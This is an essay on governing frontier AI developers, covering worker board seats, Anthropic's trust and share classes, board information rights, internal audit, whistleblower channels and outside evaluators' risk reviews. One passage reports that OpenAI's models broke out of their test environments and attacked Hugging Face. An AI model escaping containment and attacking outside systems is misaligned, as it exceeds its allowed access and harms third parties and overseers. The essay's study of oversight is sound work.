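Barring shareholders from voting in staff elections would disqualify much of the workforce at a developer that pays everyone partly in shares. Giving their votes less weight might not change the result. If 4,000 of 5,000 employees hold valuable shares and each gets half a vote, they still outvote the others by 2,000 to 1,000. The others could win only if each shareholder's vote counted for less than a quarter, and few staff would accept such an election as fair.

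A more modest step is to count votes by person instead of by share. According to *Amoral Drift*, Anthropic's charter of May 2024 let holders of common stock, typically founders and employees, elect one of five directors. This resembles a worker seat, except that a founder with 1,000 times as many shares as a junior engineer would have 1,000 times the votes. A Delaware company could instead give each employee a special share with one vote and no right to profits.

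Restricting the candidates is easier than restricting the voters. The rules could require a worker director to sell all shares in the company before taking office, as a safety director would, and to receive cash instead of new shares. But this would give senior researchers with large holdings good reason not to stand, and the voters would still own their shares. Limiting worker directors to a single three-year term would at least mean they didn't need the voters' approval again, though the company would lose an experienced director at the end of each term.

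Besides the board seats, the Senate staff want large companies to give workers at least 20% of their stock over ten years. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $170 billion, or $17 million each for a workforce of 10,000. The plan would spread the gains from AI more widely, as intended, but it would also increase the conflict of interest for the workers who elect 45% of the board. A legislator who cares about safety should choose either the board seats or the stock transfer, or put the stock in a diversified fund.

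Contractors rarely hold shares. The people who label training data or review violent and abusive material also see some of a model's failures before anyone else does. The Oxford booklet would require companies to identify these workers worldwide so that they could be represented alongside employees. It acknowledges that deciding who counts would be very hard, and suggests weighting part-time outsourced workers by the time they work and having a union represent them. Under that weighting, 20,000 contractors who each spend a tenth of their time on a developer's work would count as 2,000 employees.

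The company could drop a contracting firm before an election, so the law would need to fix the list of voters well in advance. Contractors could also be easy to intimidate, so a body such as the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) mentions, could nominate candidates who do not depend on the company for work. But most contractors know little about tests for dangerous capabilities, so they could not replace the researchers. The booklet goes too far when it suggests that people whose data trains AI should also count as labor investors, because that could give most internet users a vote and make the election impossible to run.

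Reserving a board seat for safety staff is the most direct way to bring in the relevant knowledge. Germany's separate seat for managerial staff is a precedent for giving one group of employees its own representative. However, managers decide who belongs to the group. They could transfer 101 product engineers into a safety department of 100 people, leaving the original staff in the minority. They could also abolish the department, as OpenAI did with Leike's team in May 2024. The rule should therefore define voters by the work they did over the previous year, such as testing models or securing them against theft. It could also let safety staff vote for two years after they leave, which would keep people like Leike in the electorate. Some of them will by then work for rivals, so former staff should not be allowed to stand for the seat.

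Worker directors would still report to managers at the company. German law forbids companies to obstruct worker directors or penalise them for doing the job. At an AI developer, the ban should cover dismissal, promotion, unvested shares and access to computing power, and should last for some time after the director's term ends. An outside tribunal should hear complaints. The ban would sometimes protect a poor or careless employee, but the company could tolerate this because only two or three of its thousands of workers would be directors.

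Even with job protection, a director elected by staff would be as exposed to investors' lawsuits as a safety director, so a statute that creates worker seats should explicitly allow their holders to put public safety first. A duty to the workforce alone could oblige them to defend jobs that depend on a model's release.

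## Creating safety trustees outside the board

Safety, public and worker directors all sit on the board, where other directors can outvote them. Another design gives power over the board to safety trustees, who are outside the company's management and investors and serve a public mission. Trustees choose some of the directors and can replace a director who neglects the mission, but they do not run the company.

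The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created it because becoming a public benefit corporation had not made its directors answerable to the public. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its prospectus shows where the trust fits among the others who hold power over the company.

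### How Anthropic divides its votes

The draft prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
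| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. The founders control the general vote, so they choose the other three. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

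Even after the founders' share lapses, a bidder who bought every Class A share would control only three board seats. That closes the takeover route by which Hart and Zingales expected a company to lose its social commitments. It gives less protection against pressure from suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the listing already sell it chips or computing capacity. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner adds that this does not show any supplier has used those rights as pressure. Still, a director who wants to delay a profitable model has to consider how the company will pay its bills in the meantime.

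### Choosing and replacing trustees

The trust has five seats, which the existing trustees fill by majority vote. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Before making an appointment, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Nasdaq would normally require the committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts a company whose board one holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust.

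Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026. He was on a team that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. He also sits on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. One seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

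Anthropic told investors that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of Anthropic's first trustees but left in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Such a body may be adequate for choosing directors, which takes judgement about people. But trustees who cannot interpret a dangerous-capability test will have trouble telling whether their directors are doing a good job. Reserving the vacant seat for someone who meets the standard for a safety director would help.

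Letting trustees choose their successors keeps a president, an investor or a chief executive from packing the trust with allies. It also makes the choice of the first trustees especially important, and Anthropic's founders took part in choosing them. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

One-year terms increase the risk because, if renewals need the same majority vote, three trustees could decline to renew two dissenters within a year. Nonrenewable five-year terms, with one ending each year, would protect dissenters better. A scientific academy could supply a shortlist for each vacancy so that the trustees do not recruit only people they already know.

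### What trustees may own

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's share pays nothing. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's directors, owns 26% of the company, worth about $220 billion at the May 2026 valuation. The foundation can spend that money only on its charitable purposes, but a more valuable stake lets it make bigger grants. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

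Barring trustees from holding shares does not stop them from later taking a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee. But a rule on future jobs should not depend on such evidence, because a trustee who hopes to become an executive has a reason to please the people who hire executives. If the company pays its staff partly in shares, the new job could also give the trustee the stake they were forbidden to hold.

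A drafter could bar former trustees from working for the company for two years, or for the five years that the Sanders bill would impose on its commissioners. The ban on owning shares should also cover shares in rivals and major suppliers, and should apply to the trustee's household, as it would for a safety director. A trustee with shares in a chip maker would gain from larger training runs even without owning shares in Anthropic.

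### Appointing, knowing and blocking

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share that originally let it elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By February 2026 it had the right to fill four seats. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust's appointees actually became a majority in April, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

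That majority was fragile. By early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so the vacancy gave the deciding vote to the person the board was supposed to oversee.

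According to Zinner, one of the trust's four appointments also needs a further approval. If that approval is refused, the trustees have three undisputed choices on a board of seven. Delaware law lets a charter give the votes of any empty trust seat to the trust's remaining directors, which could solve both problems.

The trustees' right to information is narrower than their right to appoint directors. Under the original design, the company had to give them advance notice of certain major actions, and they also advise its leaders on AI's risks. But trustees could receive advance notice of a merger without learning that a model had failed a safety test. They could judge the directors they appoint much better if they received the same test results as the board on the same day, along with a record of how each director voted.

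Accounts differ on whether the trust can block company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that it can. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust acts through its directors.

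Suppose a trustee learns on Monday that a model managers plan to release on Friday has failed a test. The trustee must persuade two colleagues to form a majority of the five trustees. They can then press their four directors to call a board meeting and vote to stop the release. If the directors refuse, the trustees have to find replacements, and one of those may need the additional approval. Managers could release the model before this process ended, because Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. A rule that the board must approve releases would let trustees influence decisions made within days, whereas their power to appoint directors shapes a company over years.

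### Who can dismiss the trustees

When Anthropic set up the trust, it kept a way to undo it. As Fried and Reiter described it in May 2026, a supermajority of shareholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), while Anthropic calls it a failsafe.

Anthropic had not published the full terms. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found an 85% threshold in an earlier charter, but it was unclear whether this was the failsafe. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the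 unpublished trust agreement.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the draft prospectus as letting the founders do so if employees join them. Anthropic had planned for the employees' special stock to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Outside shareholders now have less than half of the general vote, so they could not dismiss the trustees in a vote of all shareholders unless the founders agreed.

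If Mowshowitz is right, the founders can overrule the trustees who are supposed to watch their company. That power may be safer with the founders than with investors, because they created the trust voluntarily and each has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic shares. But each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so the fifth that a founder kept would still be worth about $4 billion. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to side with managers, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

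A drafter should publish the removal clause in full, including who votes, how the votes are counted and what happens to directors the trust has already appointed. Investors need this to price the shares, and the public needs it to know how much protection the trust offers.

### The case against mission guardians

Most critics of safety trustees worry that the trustees will be too weak, but Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that they may also be too strong. Fried and Reiter call people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission "self-appointed mission guardians."

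Companies appoint guardians because they believe that a company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors will not do this, and that guardians will. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians will do so. Investors cannot replace guardians, who are therefore "agents without principals". A company also cannot reward guardians for success, because it cannot measure the benefit to humanity as it can measure investors' gains by the share price.

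Without a boss or a useful incentive, guardians could do too little, giving way to founders, investors and employees who own shares. They could also do too much, costing investors a great deal and setting back the mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and think it has happened twice.

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, was the first case. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors protected the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever controlled its operations and finances. For about 20 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

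In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised counter-boycotts, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had said those sales were inconsistent with the company's mission, but Fried and Reiter argue that the announcement made them permanent.

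They interpret OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 in the same way. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and some of the researchers best known for caring about safety later left to start rival companies. They think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed little, because the foundation still appoints every director of the company and its safety committee can still block releases.

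Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic to avoid such a breakdown because its trustees know that shareholders can remove them. They predict that other companies will either copy the kill switch or have no guardians. They also warn regulators that guardians at one or two companies will do little for society, since rivals without guardians will take the business those companies turn down.

### How much two breakdowns can prove

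Fried and Reiter found just three companies of this kind, and only two whose guardians investors could not dismiss. Both had a public breakdown. But even if such boards broke down only 22% of the time, both boards would break down in about one of every 20 pairs. The sample is also not random, since a guardian board that settles its disputes quietly attracts no attention. Ben & Jerry's board settled its disputes quietly for two decades.

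The comparison group is small for good reasons. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have owners with missions but no outside investors to override. The foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk and the trust behind the chocolate maker Hershey do have outside investors, but their missions fit well with profit. Excluding these companies makes the argument more precise, but nearly all the evidence then comes from two disputes. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

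The harm to investors is less certain than the phrase "double trouble" implies. Unilever's shares also suffered in January 2022, when shareholders objected to its £50 billion attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business. OpenAI's directors put investors' money at risk, but the company's valuation rose more than tenfold from early 2024 to May 2026. Whether the directors defeated their own mission depends on why they dismissed Altman, and WilmerHale's review did not attribute the dismissal to safety concerns. Fried and Reiter write only that safety was apparently part of the reason, and that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

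The missions also differ. Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on a foreign conflict that was unrelated to the safety of the company's ice cream, and many customers disagreed with it. Trustees who block a model because it helps people make biological weapons would be dealing with a hazard in the company's own product. But Anthropic's stated purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", is broader than an ice cream company's social mission, and a trustee could use it to justify a position on almost any political question. Fried and Reiter's warning is therefore a good reason to limit trustees' power over releases to listed hazards, such as a failed safety test.

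Another explanation for both breakdowns is that the guardians had too little practical power. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the operations and could undo it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff or the computing power. If so, a drafter should give trustees a narrow power that managers cannot undo rather than a broad one that they can.

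### The price of a removal clause

Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch, which lets shareholders dismiss the trustees, makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little. In the hypothetical company worth $850 billion, shareholders would gain $1.5 billion on average by dismissing trustees who opposed the early release, while the outsiders who would bear most of the expected harm have no vote. The kill switch therefore weakens trustees when shareholders stand to gain from putting outsiders at risk, which is the situation that justifies having trustees.

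Trustees might also approve a release they considered too dangerous because they expected to be voted out otherwise, and no one outside would learn that the kill switch was the reason. The fact that nobody has used a kill switch is therefore weak evidence that trustees are free to act.

One compromise is to let a supermajority of shareholders vote to remove the trustees, but have the trustees keep their powers for six more months and publish their reasons for the disputed decision. Shareholders could still end a feud like the years-long one at Ben & Jerry's, but they could not reverse a safety decision over a weekend, and a government would have time to examine the model. Investors would object that six months is a long time to lose to a competitor, and Fried and Reiter's point about rivals without such safeguards supports them. The objection would be much weaker if a law imposed the same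 delay on every frontier developer.

A drafter could also limit removal to listed causes, such as taking a bribe or leaking secrets, and have an outside tribunal decide whether one had occurred. This protects trustees better than a delay does, but it gives shareholders no way to remove trustees who are honest but badly wrong.

### Ethics boards that advise

An AI ethics board is easier to set up than a body of trustees because a company can create one without changing its charter. It is usually a panel of outside experts who advise the company on its products and policies. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out five design questions for such boards in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), and these questions also apply to trustees.

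| Design question | Typical advisory ethics board | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| What is it responsible for? | Whatever the company refers to it | Choosing four directors and advising leaders |
| What is its legal structure? | A panel that the company can dissolve | A separate trust that holds a special share |
| Who sits on it? | People the company picks | People the existing trustees pick |
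| Are its decisions binding? | No | Its appointments are, but its advice is not |
| What resources does it have? | Whatever the company provides | Five seats, and three of the four trustees in office have demanding jobs elsewhere |

A company can easily dissolve or ignore an advisory panel. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then cancelled it about a week later after employees protested against one of the members. In 2022 a majority of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against a trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it was developing such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Public resignation is an advisory board's strongest means of pressure, but the board can use it only once and only if its members are free to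 explain themselves.

An ethics board can also have binding power over a narrow subject. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, while the board's broader policy recommendations are advisory. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust to pay for the board, so managers cannot end a case by cutting the board's budget. An AI developer could similarly let an expert panel decide one defined question, such as whether a test for biological-weapons risk met the company's published standard.

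Schuett and colleagues' question about resources exposes a weakness in both designs, because part-time members without staff depend on managers for facts. The two designs could fill each other's gaps. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors but include no career specialist in AI safety, while managers can ignore the advice of an ethics board full of specialists. If the ethics board reported to the trustees instead of management, the trustees would have independent advice on the tests, and the specialists would be advising people who could act on it.

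## Making sure the board hears about safety problems

Trustees and directors can act on a failed test only if someone tells them about it, and in most companies that person works for the managers who want to release the model. Former OpenAI directors say the company's managers left them uninformed about much more than test results.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she had concluded that Sam Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), the launch was one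 example of the behaviour that led the board to dismiss him.

Two other former directors gave similar accounts. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Directors also worried that he was not disclosing possible conflicts of interest. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him, so her account alone would be weak evidence, but Toner and McCauley agree with her on this point.

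According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal panel that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". The assurance she described was given to her, not to the board. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. He asked David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk on nonprofit governance, to assume that this was true. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury never ruled on the facts he was asked to assume.

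Altman disputes that he is dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In closing, OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had wanted to control a for-profit OpenAI himself, and that two state attorneys general now oversee the foundation, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Toner gave her account of the ChatGPT launch on a podcast in 2024, Bret Taylor, the board's chair, cited WilmerHale's finding in response that safety concerns had not caused Altman's dismissal. None of these replies contradicts her account of the launch.

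OpenAI's managers may honestly have thought ChatGPT too minor for the board, since the company presented it as a research preview and built it on a type of model that it already sold to developers. If so, the case for written rules is stronger, because honest managers are more likely than dishonest ones to follow a list of events that they must report to directors.

By 2026 OpenAI had a new board with a safety committee, but safety warnings could still reach executives without reaching the board. Two employees warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The workers said that no new protocols followed.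 Months later OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Times did not report whether any director had seen the emails.

### The right to ask

Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. A company that refuses has to show that the purpose is improper. This right is strong, but a director has to know what to ask for. Toner, for example, could not have requested the launch plan for a product she had never heard of.

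OpenAI's safety framework goes further and lets the board's Safety and Security Committee "require reports and information" from the company's leaders, but the committee still has to ask. Trustees outside the board lack even the statutory right and have only the rights their agreement gives them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust may request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

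A drafter should therefore make the company responsible for informing the board. The charter can list events that managers must report without being asked, with a deadline for each. It can also let safety directors question any employee without a manager in the room, and give those directors a budget to hire advisers managers did not choose.

### Three lines and one filter

Large companies commonly manage risk using the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the staff who build and run a product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set standards and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, an in-house team that checks the company's risk controls and reports to the board, not to management.

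Suppose a developer's framework requires a filter to block at least 99.5% of requests for help with biological weapons before a model is released. The product team tries 1,000 requests, the filter misses four, and the team records a pass at 99.6%. The risk team notices that all the requests were in English and repeats the test in five other languages. There the filter blocks only 97%, letting through six times the permitted share. The head of product releases the model anyway, under a 30-day waiver, while engineers improve the filter.

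Later that year, the internal auditors pull the records of all nine waivers that managers have granted and find that six ran past their end dates without a new test. The product team had not wanted to reopen the matter, and the risk team had moved on to the next model. Without the auditors, directors would have known about at most one weak filter, and not about the wider problem of waivers staying in effect after their end dates.

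Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. A frontier developer could easily have the same problem, because its star researchers are harder to replace than its compliance staff.

### Managers' reports and the chief risk officer

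A report from management can mislead directors without containing a false sentence. Managers choose its subjects, comparisons and date, and they can hide a problem among details. Mowshowitz counted 186 pages in Anthropic's August report, most of them new. Few part-time directors will read a document that long every few months, let alone notice what it leaves out.

A chief risk officer is supposed to give directors a second opinion from someone who does not have to ship the product. The job fails if the officer depends on the chief executive. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a government-relations post in 2007 after she opposed its increasing risk-taking, and the bank collapsed the next year. American banking rules now require a large bank's chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which must receive the officer's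 reports at least quarterly.

Among AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to creating such a post. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published frameworks of 12 developers and found that only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions and oversees compliance with the company's policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. The difference matters because an officer who approves a release and then reports on whether it was safe is judging their own decision.

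In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He plainly had the knowledge and standing to be heard. But a chief science officer is responsible for building better models, and each founder's shares are now worth billions of dollars. A drafter should separate the two jobs and have the board's independent directors appoint the risk officer, set the officer's pay and approve any dismissal or transfer. The officer should also meet those directors every quarter without other managers present, so that asking for a private meeting does not itself cause alarm.

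A drawback of this reporting line is that colleagues who see the risk officer as the board's informer may stop sharing doubts with the risk team. Giving directors the same figures that managers see, on the same day, reduces this suspicion because the officer then has less to report in secret.

### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate view of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Other industries have used internal audit for decades, so developers would not have to invent it. He conceded that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

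*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses practical choices, including what auditors examine. They can examine the model, for example by checking whether a dangerous-capability test measures real behaviour. They can examine the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. Or they can examine governance, meaning who may approve a release, who may override an objection and whether the records show that they followed the rules.

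Checking the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and delays releases, and its results go out of date as people find new ways round the safeguards. Governance audits are cheap, and their findings last longer because approval rules change slowly, so a new audit team should probably begin with them. An auditor who knew nothing about neural networks could have tested the claim Murati described by spending an afternoon comparing OpenAI's list of releases with its lawyers' written clearances.

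It is harder to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. They favour different schedules for different subjects. A company might audit its approval rules once a year, its monitoring every quarter, and its release records before each major model release.

The paper also favors a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees can see secrets that a developer would never send to an accounting firm, and outsiders are less afraid of the company's staff. But each additional person with access to a model's code or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) increases the risk of theft. The paper's proposed safeguards include tiered access, time limits and clean rooms, where auditors can inspect sensitive material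 but cannot take it away.

These measures don't protect against a chief executive who controls the audit team's budget. Schuett's worry about capture is most serious at companies whose founders still run them. The usual defence, which also suits a risk officer, is for the board to hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. If the directors are close to the founders, the drafter should have a copy of every audit report sent to the safety trustees.

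### Staff who go over their managers' heads

The best argument for a worker director is that employees often see a problem before an auditor does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees a simpler route to the board. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must let these employees report anonymously when they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

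The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share all reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This is the closest American law comes to giving directors a right to hear about AI dangers from someone other than management.

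The channel has three weak points. It covers only employees whose job is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. Anonymity offers little protection when only five people ran the test. The quarterly duty applies to reports made through the company's process, so an engineer who emails an executive instead, as the two at OpenAI did, may never trigger it.

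The company cannot fully fix the second weakness, but it can have an outside firm receive reports and remove identifying details. The others can be fixed in the wording of a charter or statute, which could open the process to anyone who works on the models and treat any written safety objection sent to an executive as a disclosure if the executive has not resolved it within 30 days. Some trivial complaints would reach the board, but directors could read one-line summaries of them in a few minutes.

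The best published commitments were made before the statute. Anthropic's framework, as Stelling and colleagues described it, let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protected them from retaliation, and sent complaints about that officer's conduct to directors. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25% on the same criterion because it had a whistleblower policy but did not commit to non-retaliation.

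### Outside evaluators and the missing factor of two

Among these sources, only an outside evaluator has a career that does not depend on the company, though its income may. The clearest test so far involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research. The estimate matters because a developer that improves its models much faster than before has less time to notice that one is dangerous.

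Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

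METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed.

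The case is good evidence that an outsider with access can correct a company's published account. It is less clear whether the outsider also corrected what Anthropic's directors believed, because the doubts were in the private report, where a director who read closely would have seen them. The public wording left them out, and a summary written for busy directors can do the same.

In May 2026, an earlier review by METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public text, and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix setting out the differences. Publishing both versions is worth requiring because it lets directors see what an evaluator thought before the company replied.

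The value of such a review depends on the terms of access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November work, METR saw a great deal of internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

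METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it stressed that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Readers outside the company therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence it found most informative.

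Directors already owe the company confidentiality, so concern about helping competitors is no reason to keep the evaluator's full review from them. The evaluator should send it to the whole board before the company sees a draft of the public version. The concern does apply to a director with ties to a rival or a chip supplier, which is a good reason for the strict conflict-of-interest rules that safety seats would carry.

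The other weakness is evaluators' financial ties to the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Yet Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged, when announcing the deal, that pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, the board's independent directors could choose the evaluator and sign the contract, so that managers cannot drop a firm for an unwelcome finding.

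### What the law expects directors to know

Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have required directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about serious problems. The case concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The state's Supreme Court later held that directors are liable if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from damages as it can for carelessness.

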